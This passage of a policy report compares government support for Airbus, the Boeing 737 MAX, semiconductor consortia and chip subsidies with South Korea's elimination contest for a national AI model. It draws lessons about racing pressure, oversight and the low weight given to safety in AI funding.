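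In late October the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that his office still had no details and warned that the loan might violate the truce. The EU rejected the charge and said it was "fully committed" to the 2021 deal, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*, points out that the dispute could also endanger the wider US-EU trade agreement. The loan may well be on market terms, but outsiders cannot see the terms to check. Air Freight News reports that Airbus has discussed developing a new jet as early as 2030, so the next round of competition may already have begun.

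The Airbus case supports the idea that a single consortium can end a domestic race and intensify an international one. The states restrained each other's subsidies for a while in the 1990s, and the price data suggest that the limits had some effect. But aircraft subsidies are fairly easy to see, because an airliner takes years to develop and parliaments vote on much of the money. States that tried to limit each other's AI funding would have less time to notice a violation.

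### The A320neo and the 737 MAX

Airbus and Boeing also competed for customers, and this race affected safety. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of the A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace its 737, which dated from the 1960s. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing dropped the new design and put larger engines on the 737, which was quicker and cheaper. This is unusually clear evidence of racing pressure, since a rival's product changed what Boeing built and when.

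The new engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, and could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor failed, it could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed.

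The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified the first 737 MAX model in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts. False sensor readings had set off MCAS in both crashes.

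*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, described heavy pressure at Boeing to compete with the A320neo, cut costs and keep to the schedule. Managers had put a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of 1 million dollars per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator, which gave Boeing a reason to play down any new system that might lead to such a requirement. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, a new flight-control system, activated by mistake in a simulator, and he considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within four seconds.

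The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so readers might discount some of its judgments, but the main facts come from Boeing's documents and its employees' testimony. These facts do not prove that Boeing would have designed MCAS properly without a rival. Airbus faced the same competition, and the A320neo had no comparable crashes. Racing pressure seems to have made mistakes more likely and managers less willing to hear about them.

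Boeing employees did much of the certification work. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to check compliance on its behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House Transportation Committee, 39 per cent of respondents had felt undue pressure in this role. The FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. When the committee announced its final report, it blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing. European regulators also let manufacturers check part of their own work, so delegation alone does not explain the 737 Max crashes. Delegation is dangerous when the regulator cannot tell which delegated parts matter most. A ministry that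 depends on AI developers to test their own models faces the same difficulty.

### Why flying still became safer

Over the same decades, flying became much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, estimated the risk of dying on a commercial flight at one death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the later period includes the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes. For roughly the second half of this time, Airbus and Boeing were the only two large manufacturers. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race between two bitter rivals is very dangerous, so aviation must differ from the model in some way.

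One difference is that neither manufacturer may sell an airliner without a certificate. The rules apply to both, so a company cannot gain much by openly leaving out a required precaution. The agency that issues the certificates is also separate from the one that hands out the subsidies. A trade ministry that has lent money for an aircraft loses if certification takes longer, because repayments start later, but the safety agency has no loan to recover.

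Certification explains only part of the improvement. Engines became more reliable, cockpit warning systems and pilot training improved, and investigators published the causes of accidents so that other airlines could avoid them. Manufacturers also have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes, because passengers notice them at once. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed. In the MAX case, the independent check was weak, competition was intense, and the result was much worse than usual, which fits the view that certification matters.

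Having more than one regulator also helped. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union's aviation agency did so the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March. The European agency later did its own review before letting the aircraft return. European authorities had never funded the MAX, but they could keep it out of European airspace, and Boeing needed European customers. A government with a large market can therefore have leverage in overseeing a developer it does not fund. It would have less leverage over an AI company that withheld its best model from that market or used it only internally.

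### What the partner governments could enforce

The partner governments had the most success with conditions about where work was done. Everyone could see which factory built the wings, and moving the work would have been slow and expensive. The governments could also collect a levy on each aircraft delivered, because Airbus could not hide deliveries. They had much less power over whether Airbus controlled its costs or kept building an aircraft that lost money.

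The clearest example is the A380 loan deal that Germany signed with Airbus in 2018. The deal ruled out cancelling the aircraft through 2028, according to an economy ministry report described in Rinke, Shalal and Chambers (2019), *Germany sees 750 million euro potential risk from scrapping of Airbus A380*. Airbus announced the cancellation the next year anyway. The ministry was considering what it could reclaim, but Altmaier, the economy minister, publicly demanded that Airbus find replacement jobs for the German workers. He may have judged that forcing a company to build aircraft nobody wanted would cost Germany more.

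Jobs had made it hard for governments to withdraw long before that. When Britain announced its loan for the A380's wings, the government expected the project to create 22,000 jobs and protect another 62,000, according to Hansard (2000). That comes to about 24,000 pounds of lending for each new job. Ministers had reason to prefer a high estimate, and nearly two thirds of the new jobs were indirect, outside the aircraft industry and its suppliers. But once a government has published such figures, any later minister who refuses money has to explain what will happen to those workers. According to Hansard (1988), Britain had gone further in the 1980s, when it promised to back British Aerospace's financial obligations to Airbus. A company with such a promise has little reason to fear that the state will let it fail.

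Britain could leave in 1969 without losing much, because few jobs depended on the aircraft then. Its departure did not stop the project or change it much, because France and West Germany kept paying. Later, a country that refused to contribute risked losing its share of the work to a partner that would. Governments were competing with each other for Airbus's factories, the reverse of a funding tournament, in which companies compete for a government's money.

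## Semiconductor programmes in Japan, the United States, Taiwan and China

Nearly every country that makes advanced chips has subsidised the industry, but in very different ways. In the 1970s and 1980s, Japan and the United States paid rival companies to do research together. Taiwan developed the technology in a public institute and then founded companies to use it. China's state fund buys shares in firms throughout the industry. More recently, the United States has supported several manufacturers, while Japan is relying on one new company to produce the most advanced chips.

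### Five rivals and a shared laboratory

Japanese manufacturers were behind IBM in the mid-1970s. From 1976 to 1980 the industry ministry, then called MITI, sponsored a joint project for five of them (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting more than 100,000 components on one chip. According to the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations*, the goal was to draw finer circuit patterns with beams of electrons. The companies set up a joint laboratory for basic research but did most of the work in their own. They then competed with one another, each developing its own chips.

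The National Academies put the government's share of the budget at 60 per cent. Other histories give about 40 per cent, or 29 billion yen out of 74 billion. The companies had to repay the government's money if they profited from the technology, an arrangement somewhat like Airbus's launch aid.

The five companies found it hard to trust one another. The project also struggled to attract their best researchers because its goal of catching up with IBM was so near-term. A later joint laboratory with nine companies (1981–1986) worked on chips that combine light and electronics, which were further from the market. Observers thought that its neutral site and more basic research allowed unusually frank discussions between rivals. As the companies came to trust each other, the government directed the work less.

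People still disagree about how much the VLSI project achieved. METI, as the ministry is now called, points out that Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988, and that products using the project's results earned more than 2.2 trillion yen in five years. Sigurdson's *VLSI Revisited* (2004) also attributes Japan's success partly to the project. At one point in the 1980s, Japanese companies supplied about 90 per cent of the world's 256K memory chips. Nikon and Canon overtook an American company that had dominated the market for machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon. The project also caused a trade dispute because Americans saw it as unfair "targeting" of an industry, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*.

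But the sales figure covers everything that used the project's results, including any sales that would have happened without it. NTT, the state telephone company, ran a separate project at about the same time, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan credits it with leading the development of the type of memory that became Japan's mainstay. It is therefore hard to say how much of the rise in market share was due to the five companies' cooperation.

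Joint research did not keep Japan ahead either. From the mid-1990s the country set up many more consortia to win back its lead, but they had had little success when Sigurdson wrote. He cites critics who blame company managers for staying with memory chips too long while Korean rivals undercut them. Better shared research could not have corrected that mistake, because each company chose its own products.

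### SEMATECH and its suppliers

American antitrust law discouraged this kind of cooperation until 1984, when Congress gave registered research consortia a partial exemption. Over the next few years American manufacturers lost market share to Japanese companies, and in 1987 and 1988 fourteen of them, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH. The Defense Department agreed to pay up to 100 million dollars a year, about half the budget.

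Each member of SEMATECH paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of 1 million dollars and a maximum of 15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). A company with sales of 50 million dollars therefore paid 2 per cent, and one with sales of 3 billion paid half a per cent. Executives at smaller firms complained that they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers. Members lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months.

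SEMATECH's rules did not let it sell chips. At first it mainly bought manufacturing equipment, experimented with it on its own production lines and passed the results to members. Around 1990 it began to pay equipment makers to develop better machines. Its spending on projects with them rose from under 30 million dollars in 1989 to about 130 million in 1991, more than half its budget. It probably made this change because its members regarded their own manufacturing methods as secrets but bought machines from many of the same suppliers. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had abandoned its original purpose and was handing out cash to equipment companies.

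The change probably helped the rest of the industry. SEMATECH at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members equipment developed with its help. It suspended this rule in late 1991 after protests, though members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else.

The US government stopped funding SEMATECH in 1996. Flamm and Wang report in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the members then contributed more than before, and that the consortium soon admitted foreign companies. The government could end its support much more easily than Airbus's sponsors, because SEMATECH had no product to rescue and few jobs depended on it.

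### Did members do more research or just spend less?

Irwin and Klenow compared 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993, including six SEMATECH members, and adjusted for differences between firms and years. They found that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales. At 1.4 per cent of the members' 1991 sales of 20.7 billion dollars, the reduction would be about 300 million dollars a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's research spending. The spending figures include SEMATECH fees, so members must have cut their own research by even more.

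Spending can fall without a loss of knowledge. Suppose each of 14 firms would have spent 10 million dollars testing the same machine. If SEMATECH tests it once and shares the results, total spending falls from 140 million to 10 million dollars and every firm still learns how the machine performs. Irwin and Klenow think this is roughly what happened. They argue that such savings don't justify a subsidy, because firms can save money by cooperating without one. A subsidy would make more sense if it led members to pay for research that also benefits other firms, but then their spending should have risen.

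Flamm and Wang found serious problems with the estimate. When they reran the analysis on the original data, one published reduction of 1.04 per cent of sales shrank to 0.01 per cent, but another, of 1.53 per cent, held up. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make chips. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. They conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced members' research spending somewhat.

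They also dispute what a fall in research spending would show. Sharing research can make new projects worthwhile. Suppose two firms each need 60 million dollars of preparatory research before spending 50 million on a product that will earn 100 million. Neither will start alone, because it would lose 10 million. If they share the preparatory research, each spends 80 million and makes a profit of 20 million, and total research spending rises from zero to 160 million. A consortium can reduce spending on some research while prompting new projects, so a net fall does not show that it led to no new research. A net fall also does not show that the subsidy was wasted, because inventors may gain less than society does even when nobody copies them.

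The American industry recovered in these years, and many people gave SEMATECH part of the credit. But the dollar also fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips to the processors that American firms made well. SEMATECH's members kept paying for it after 1996, which is better evidence that it was useful to them, but doesn't show whether they would have started it without public money.

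### Taiwan's concentrated bet

Taiwan's economy consisted mostly of small and medium-sized firms that could not easily pay for a chip industry. In the mid-1970s the government set up a public research institute, later called ERSO, which built a pilot plant with technology from the American company RCA. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) describes how the state took on all the risk of the early research and then moved the technology into private industry through licences and spin-off companies. One spin-off was TSMC, founded in 1987. The government provided nearly half its capital, and the Dutch company Philips provided more than a quarter.

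TSMC makes chips that other companies design. When it started, most large chip companies ran their own factories. Today about 90 per cent of chip companies have none, and Taiwan makes about 59 per cent of the silicon wafers they order from outside manufacturers.

Chip manufacturing favours concentration because factories learn by doing. Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning effect of around 22 per cent, which in the usual definition means that unit costs fall by 22 per cent each time a manufacturer's experience doubles. A simplified version of their model is:

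cost = constant × experience^(−0.36)

experience = own past output + µ × rivals' past output

Here µ measures how much a company learns from its rivals' production. If a government splits its support for a fixed amount of production equally between two companies that learn nothing from each other (µ = 0), each has half the experience that a single company would have, and its costs are 28 per cent higher. If µ is 0.5, costs are only 11 per cent higher. If µ is 1, splitting production does not raise costs. A government that supports several manufacturers can therefore reduce this cost disadvantage by helping them learn from each other.

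AI developers also learn from training models, but the comparison with chipmaking is loose. A chip factory repeats the same process millions of times, while a developer trains only a few frontier models, each different from the last.

TSMC was also a better-informed bet than it looks in hindsight. The institute had spent a decade testing the technology and had already spun off another manufacturer, United Microelectronics. Philips shared the risk, and foreign customers could judge the chips for themselves. But TSMC's success created a new problem, the risk of concentrating production in parts of East Asia. Bown and Wang (2024) name this risk and China's rise as the two main reasons governments now worry about chips.

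### China's Big Fund

In 2014 China created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised about 139 billion yuan (22 billion dollars) in its first phase, 204 billion yuan in a second in 2019 and 344 billion yuan in a third in 2024. The fund buys shares in manufacturers, chip designers and equipment makers, so many of the companies it backs are one another's suppliers and customers rather than rivals. Local governments have also invested large sums.

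The fund has had some successes. It backed SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, which made the 7-nanometre processor for a 2023 Huawei phone despite American export controls. It also backed YMTC, which became a serious competitor in memory chips. But Goldberg and colleagues cite figures from around the start of the decade showing that China had only about 7 per cent of the world market in chip fabrication and 1 per cent in the tools for it. They found no country except the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Until the 2010s, China's home market was too small to persuade foreign companies to transfer their technology.

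The worst failure was HSMC, a Wuhan company founded in 2017 that planned to spend 128 billion yuan on making advanced chips, although it had never made any. It hired a respected former TSMC executive and won the backing of a district government. By 2020 it had run out of money. The local authorities took it over and, in 2021, dismissed its staff with the factory still unfinished. The Big Fund had not invested in HSMC. Many funders in China's system could have turned the company down, but it needed only one that would not check its claims properly.

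In 2022 investigators detained the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and several managers of the company that ran its investments. In 2025 Zhao Weiguo, the former head of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group that the fund supported, received a suspended death sentence for corruption. Backing many companies does not prevent corruption or capture if a small group of officials chooses them all. It may give them more opportunities to take bribes, since each investment is a separate decision.

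### The CHIPS Act and the Intel stake

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside 39 billion dollars for chip factories. The Commerce Department gave the largest awards to Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron, each of which competes with at least one of the others. It paid in instalments as companies met agreed milestones and could reclaim the money if they broke certain terms. The milestones served as stage gates, but a company that missed one did not automatically lose its place to a rival.

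Intel signed an agreement for up to 7.9 billion dollars in November 2024 and had received 2.2 billion by August 2025. The department then agreed to take shares in exchange for the rest. Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 22 August, the government would pay the remaining 5.7 billion dollars early, along with 3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military, and receive up to 433 million shares at about 20.50 dollars each. Intel (2025) put total government investment, including the earlier grants, at 11.1 billion dollars.

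Five days later, the two sides amended the original agreement. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the changes:

| Conditions removed | Conditions kept |
|---|---|
| Project milestones and certain other conditions for payment | No use of the awards for dividends or share buybacks |
| The government's share of each project's cash flow above agreed thresholds | No use of the awards for facilities outside the United States |
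| Workforce requirements, except those in law | Limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries |
| Most other restrictions | Limits on joint research, licensing and changes of control involving certain foreign parties |

The department paid the full 5.7 billion dollars on the day of the amendment, so it can no longer withhold that money if Intel delays a factory, although it can still demand repayment if Intel breaks the remaining conditions. Intel had certified that it had already spent at least 7.9 billion dollars on the projects, which is an argument for paying. But the projects were unfinished, and the milestones were the department's main way of making sure Intel completed them.

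The shares give the government little formal control. It has to vote with Intel's board unless a proposal would breach the deal or damage the company's relationship with the government. It also received warrants, which are rights to buy another 240.5 million shares at 20 dollars each, but it can use them only if Intel's stake in its contract-manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent within five years. If Intel's shares were worth 40 dollars then, the government would gain about 4.8 billion dollars at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants therefore discourage Intel from selling the business, but they don't require it to build anything.

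The government may have gained informal influence over Intel. Intel warned its investors that the government might have different interests from other shareholders and has "substantial additional powers" over the laws that affect the company. Officials can use such influence without publishing conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether they are using it to protect the public or Intel. The stake also means that a department that decides on subsidies and export rules for several companies now gains financially when Intel beats the others.

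In September 2025, a month after the deal, the chip designer Nvidia agreed to invest 5 billion dollars in Intel at 23.28 dollars a share. The Commerce Department made a similar deal in December, agreeing to give xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chip production, up to 150 million dollars of CHIPS money in return for a stake. The Intel deal is now more than a year old, so the government may sell its shares, but only in large public offerings.

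### Japan's bet on Rapidus

Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Japan with technology from IBM. They put in 7.3 billion yen between them. By June 2026 the government had provided 2.6 trillion yen (about 16 billion dollars), as TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) reported.

Rapidus (2026) announced that month that the latest instalment was a share purchase of 150 billion yen. This brought the capital Rapidus had raised to 425 billion yen, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026). Even if private investors had supplied all of the other 275 billion yen, they would have put in only about a tenth as much as the government.

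*Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported in July that Rapidus had a 2-nanometre prototype, a 2027 deadline and about 60 potential customers, none of which had committed to large orders. In October the ministry planned to invest another 400 billion yen by fiscal 2029, which would bring public support to about 3 trillion yen (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus*, 2026).

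Chip factories need investment in stages, so further funding is not in itself a sign of a soft budget constraint. The test will come if Rapidus reaches its deadline without a large customer, because the ministry would then have to either pay for production that nobody has ordered or admit that the investment had failed. Japan would still have some advanced production if Rapidus closed, since the ministry also subsidises TSMC's factories in Kumamoto.

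Formally, Japan has more control over Rapidus than the United States has over Intel. The ministry said in 2025 that it would hold a golden share, which carries a veto over major management decisions. The veto would let it block a foreign takeover, for example, but would not help Rapidus find customers, which is the company's most pressing problem.

### Does one country's support provoke another's?

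Governments have copied each other's chip programmes for decades. Flamm and Wang report that Japan's VLSI project helped inspire SEMATECH, which in turn greatly influenced the consortia that Japan created in the mid-1990s. Martín Espejo (2026), writing for the trade policy monitor Global Trade Alert, finds that subsidies now spread quickly among major economies and that import restrictions often follow.

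The chip shortage that began in 2020 and worries about Taiwan gave many governments the same reasons to act at about the same time, so this pattern does not prove that each subsidy provoked the next. Goldberg and colleagues find that China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India have all greatly increased their support since 2020, but do not estimate how much of the increase was a response to other countries. They leave a simulation of a "subsidy race" to future work.

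A chip subsidy takes business from foreign manufacturers, but it also makes chips cheaper for foreign buyers. If knowledge crosses borders, it may also make foreign manufacturers more efficient. Goldberg and colleagues find strong evidence of this kind of learning, so a subsidy race could in principle leave the world better off. That benefit depends on companies being willing and allowed to share what they know, and export controls reduce it. Their economic model also covers only costs and output. An AI race that produced more capable models at lower cost could still be harmful if it also made a disaster more likely.

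Governments may also overestimate how much support their rivals give. Goldberg and colleagues find that China's support is comparable to other countries' after adjusting for the size of its market. This result is uncertain because their database of policies leaves out much of China's financial support. Their other method treats a country's unexplained cost advantage as a subsidy, so its accuracy depends on how well they account for other influences on costs.

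### Could rival AI developers share safety research?

In both the VLSI project and SEMATECH, companies shared work on tools and methods they all needed and competed on their products. They cooperated most easily on research far from the market or on equipment they bought from others. Much AI safety research is similar, in that every developer needs tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to monitor its models, and few customers choose a model because its developer has a better test for deception.

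The chip industry has also shared safety work on a small scale. In 1992, after a campaign by environmental and labour groups, Congress reserved about 10 million dollars of SEMATECH's public funding for safer and cleaner manufacturing methods. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have begun similar work. They founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 and helped to set up a safety research fund of a little over 10 million dollars. If the forum charged members 1 per cent of sales, as SEMATECH did, but without SEMATECH's cap, a developer with 20 billion dollars in annual revenue would owe 200 million dollars a year.

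The savings that Irwin and Klenow found would be less welcome in shared safety research. A developer could use the shared results to cut its own safety budget and spend the savings on capability, as it could with chips donated for safety work. A government that pays for shared safety research should therefore require members to maintain their own safety research, and check that they do. This requirement would matter less if shared research made further work more worthwhile, as in Flamm and Wang's example. A good shared test might do this by revealing faults that developers then have to fix.

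SEMATECH's membership rules would also be a poor model for an AI safety consortium. SEMATECH kept out foreign companies for years and gave its members new equipment first, because its purpose was to help them compete. Members of a safety consortium would benefit when outsiders used its research, since an outsider's unsafe model could harm them too. The consortium could publish most of its work and restrict only findings that would help attackers or make models much more capable. It could share those among its members as SEMATECH did, by bringing engineers from rival companies to one site. Executives at SEMATECH's member companies said technology spread most easily through direct contact between people.

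Shared research would do less to reduce racing pressure. The 1984 antitrust exemption covers joint research but not agreements on release dates, so members could develop a test together and still compete to release a model first. Similarly, in Gan's race model, a safety requirement achieved much less on its own than when combined with a limit on capability research.

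## South Korea's elimination contest for a national AI model

South Korea's national AI model project gives rival teams shared chips and data, much as the Japanese and American chip consortia let rival companies share research. The consortia left companies to compete on products, but South Korea's science ministry judges the teams' models itself and drops teams after each round. The ministry has published enough scores for outsiders to check some of its decisions.

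### Five teams and a moving target

The ministry announced the contest in June 2025. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that fifteen consortia applied, ten passed a document review, and the ministry picked five in August. Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage led the five consortia. The ministry planned to eliminate one about every six months until two remained, and to support those two until the end of 2027.

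The goal was a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). This target rises as better models are released, so a team that improves by the same proportion as the foreign leaders gets no closer to it.

The initial support was worth 200 billion won (about 145 million dollars), The Korea Times reported in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. The ministry bought data for all five teams to share, including government records and broadcast video. It also rented chips from two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, and lent them to the other three, LG, Upstage and NC AI, so two teams earned money by supplying their rivals. The ministry offered each team about 1.4 million dollars to recruit researchers from abroad,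 but Kan and colleagues report that only Upstage accepted. In return for the support, the teams had to release their models openly so that other companies could use them.

### January 2026: two teams out instead of one

The judges awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert review and 25 for user tests. LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. As planned, the ministry eliminated the lowest scorer, NC AI. But it also disqualified Naver Cloud, one of the country's best-known AI developers.

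Naver had used encoders from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Encoders turn images and sound into a form a language model can process. The licence allowed Naver to use them, but the ministry's rules did not. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* explains that teams had to train every part of the model themselves, starting from newly initialised weights. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. It accepted its elimination and did not try to re-enter the contest.

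The ministry enforced a condition against Naver, a large company, even though this left its own programme with one fewer team, which is good evidence that funding gives a government leverage for oversight. But Kan and colleagues write that the ministry settled exactly what teams could borrow only after they had submitted their models. A developer can't plan to meet a rule it learns about afterwards, so the disqualification probably changed Naver's behaviour less than a clear rule set in advance would have.

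The ministry then offered a fourth place in the second round. Naver and NC AI said they were not interested, as did Kakao, which had failed to win one of the original five places. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) gives some of the industry's reasons. A newcomer would face teams that had been working on the project since the previous year, and taking part would tie up staff and computing power that a company could use for its own plans. A second public defeat would also be embarrassing. The offer made more sense for a small company that could not get chips any other way. Motif Technologies, a startup that, like Kakao, had missed out in 2025, took the place.

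### August 2026: Motif goes out

Motif had fewer than 30 employees and had raised $17 million. Kan and colleagues estimate that computing for its new model, Motif 3, cost about $15 million, including experiments. In August the model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside index that combines nine tests of abilities such as reasoning and coding. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. The world's best model at the time scored 63.

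Five days after those scores came out, the ministry eliminated Motif. Second vice minister Ryu Je-myung praised its technology but said that it had done less well on usability and practical application. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the highest and average scores in each part of the evaluation:

| Part | Maximum | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside index | 25 | 9.5 | 11.9 (Motif) |
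| Tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA) | 15 | 13.1 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Review by ten outside experts | 35 | 28.8 | 29.5 (LG) |
| Test by 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 10.5 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| Test by 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.0 | 7.6 (LG) |

The ministry did not publish each team's total, but it gave the gaps between first and last place: 4 points for the two benchmark parts together, 2.4 for the expert review and 5 for the two user tests together. Ryu said the gaps were so small that no single part had decided the result, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

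### How a lead of 16 points shrank to four

The ministry seems to have divided the index scores by four to get contest points. Motif's index score of 47 would convert to 11.75 points, close to the 11.9 it received. Its lead of 16 index points over LG therefore became a lead of about 4 contest points. No existing model could have earned more than about 16 of the 25 points available.

Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last in both the expert review and the user tests. If so, the published figures are enough to estimate its total. Its expert score was 29.5 − 2.4 = 27.1. The best combined user score was at most 11.6 + 7.6 = 19.2 and, given the average and the 5-point gap, not much below 18.8, so Motif scored about 14 on the user tests. Its two benchmark scores add up to between 23.9 and 25.3. Its total was therefore between about 65 and 67, while the other three teams averaged about 70.

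The way the ministry converted the index scores into points affected the result as much as the official weights did. If the ministry had given the full 25 points for matching the world's best model, Motif would have gained about two points on the other teams but still finished below their average. If it had given 25 points to the best of the four teams and none to the worst, Motif would have won the round. The ministry says it agreed the criteria with the teams beforehand, so there is little reason to think it chose the scale to eliminate Motif. But a user test officially worth 25 points separated the teams more than benchmarks worth 40.

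### Keeping the best draw

The four index scores average 37.5, with a standard deviation of about 6.8. By the best-of-n formula, the best of four teams should score 1.03 standard deviations above the average, or about 44.5, and Motif scored higher. Judged by the index alone, funding several teams was worthwhile.

A funder gets this benefit only if it keeps the best team. Once Motif was out, the highest remaining score was Upstage's 37, slightly below the average of the original four. The ministry could have expected an equally good model if it had picked one of the four at random and given it the same support, without paying for the other three. Giving that team all the chips would probably have produced a better model.

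However, the index doesn't measure everything the ministry wanted. The contest was also meant to produce models that Korean companies and public bodies would use, and the ministry kept the three teams it scored highest. That leaves the question of how well the ministry's scores predict a model's value. The ministry also asked Artificial Analysis, which publishes the index, whether any team had trained its model for the test, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

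Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, quoted in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, would use such an index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 per cent of the score, so that public money is not spent on chasing a foreign ranking. He would also measure usability with figures that others can reproduce, such as response times and running costs. This would address a weakness of the August round, since outsiders cannot check whether the experts' marks for a team's future plans were sound.

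The state still has access to Motif 3, because Motif released it openly, but it has given up a direct role in the company's next model. That may matter more, because AI models become outdated within months.

### Motif's objection

On 27 August Motif announced that it had filed an objection. It wanted to see detailed scores and the reasons for the experts' marks, and to know whether users had tested the models without seeing who made them. It was not asking to return to the contest, according to Lee (2026) in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Kan and colleagues say that none of the testing was blind, so well-known companies such as LG and SK Telecom may have had an advantage.

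The ministry replied that the project was about practical use as well as performance. After the first round, it had raised the points for usability in the expert review from 10 to 15, with the teams' agreement. It said it had withheld the individual scores because they could harm the companies. This is a reasonable concern for a startup looking for investors, but Motif, the company that might have been harmed most, wanted the details. Withholding the scores also protected the judges from criticism.

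The ministry promised a decision within 15 days. The third round began in September with LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, so the objection did not change which companies competed. But on the day Motif announced its objection, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had questioned whether a system designed so long ago still suited AI that changes every few months. Nam reports that in October Ryu acknowledged the contest had "created a stigma" for the companies it eliminated. He said the ministry had seen this risk from the start and accepted it because resources were short.

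### Two points for safety

Safety counted for very little in the scoring. In January it was one of five areas in the NIA tests, which were worth 10 points out of 100. In August the tests were worth 15 points and covered seven areas: safety, mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If the areas had equal weight, safety was worth about 2 points both times. In that case, a team that ignored safety would have lost less than half as many points as separated the best and worst teams in the user tests.

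The teams also did almost equally well on the NIA tests. The best score was 13.4 and the average 13.05, so no team can have scored below 12.0. A test on which everyone scores at least 80 per cent gives developers little reward for extra precautions. The high scores may mean that all four models were fairly safe, or that the test was too easy to reveal their faults.

The experts also had some room to reward safety. Their official criteria were technology and strategy, results and plans, and wider impact, but Lee reports that the ministry said LG's model did well on reliability and risk management. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) adds that LG got credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI. LG had the highest expert score, though only 0.7 points above the average, and nobody outside the panel knows how much of this was due to safety.

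South Korea's AI Safety Institute had no announced part in the scoring. The published list of assessors consists of NIA, the ten experts from industry, universities and research institutes, the startup heads and the public panel, plus Artificial Analysis for the index. The institute may have tested the models separately, but it had no vote on who stayed in the contest and no power to veto an unsafe model.

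The ministry made originality a minimum standard and eliminated Naver for failing it, regardless of its other scores. It did not set a minimum standard for safety, so a team could make up for a poor safety result with a slightly better chatbot. The ministry could have set one by, for example, requiring every model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before the judges scored it.

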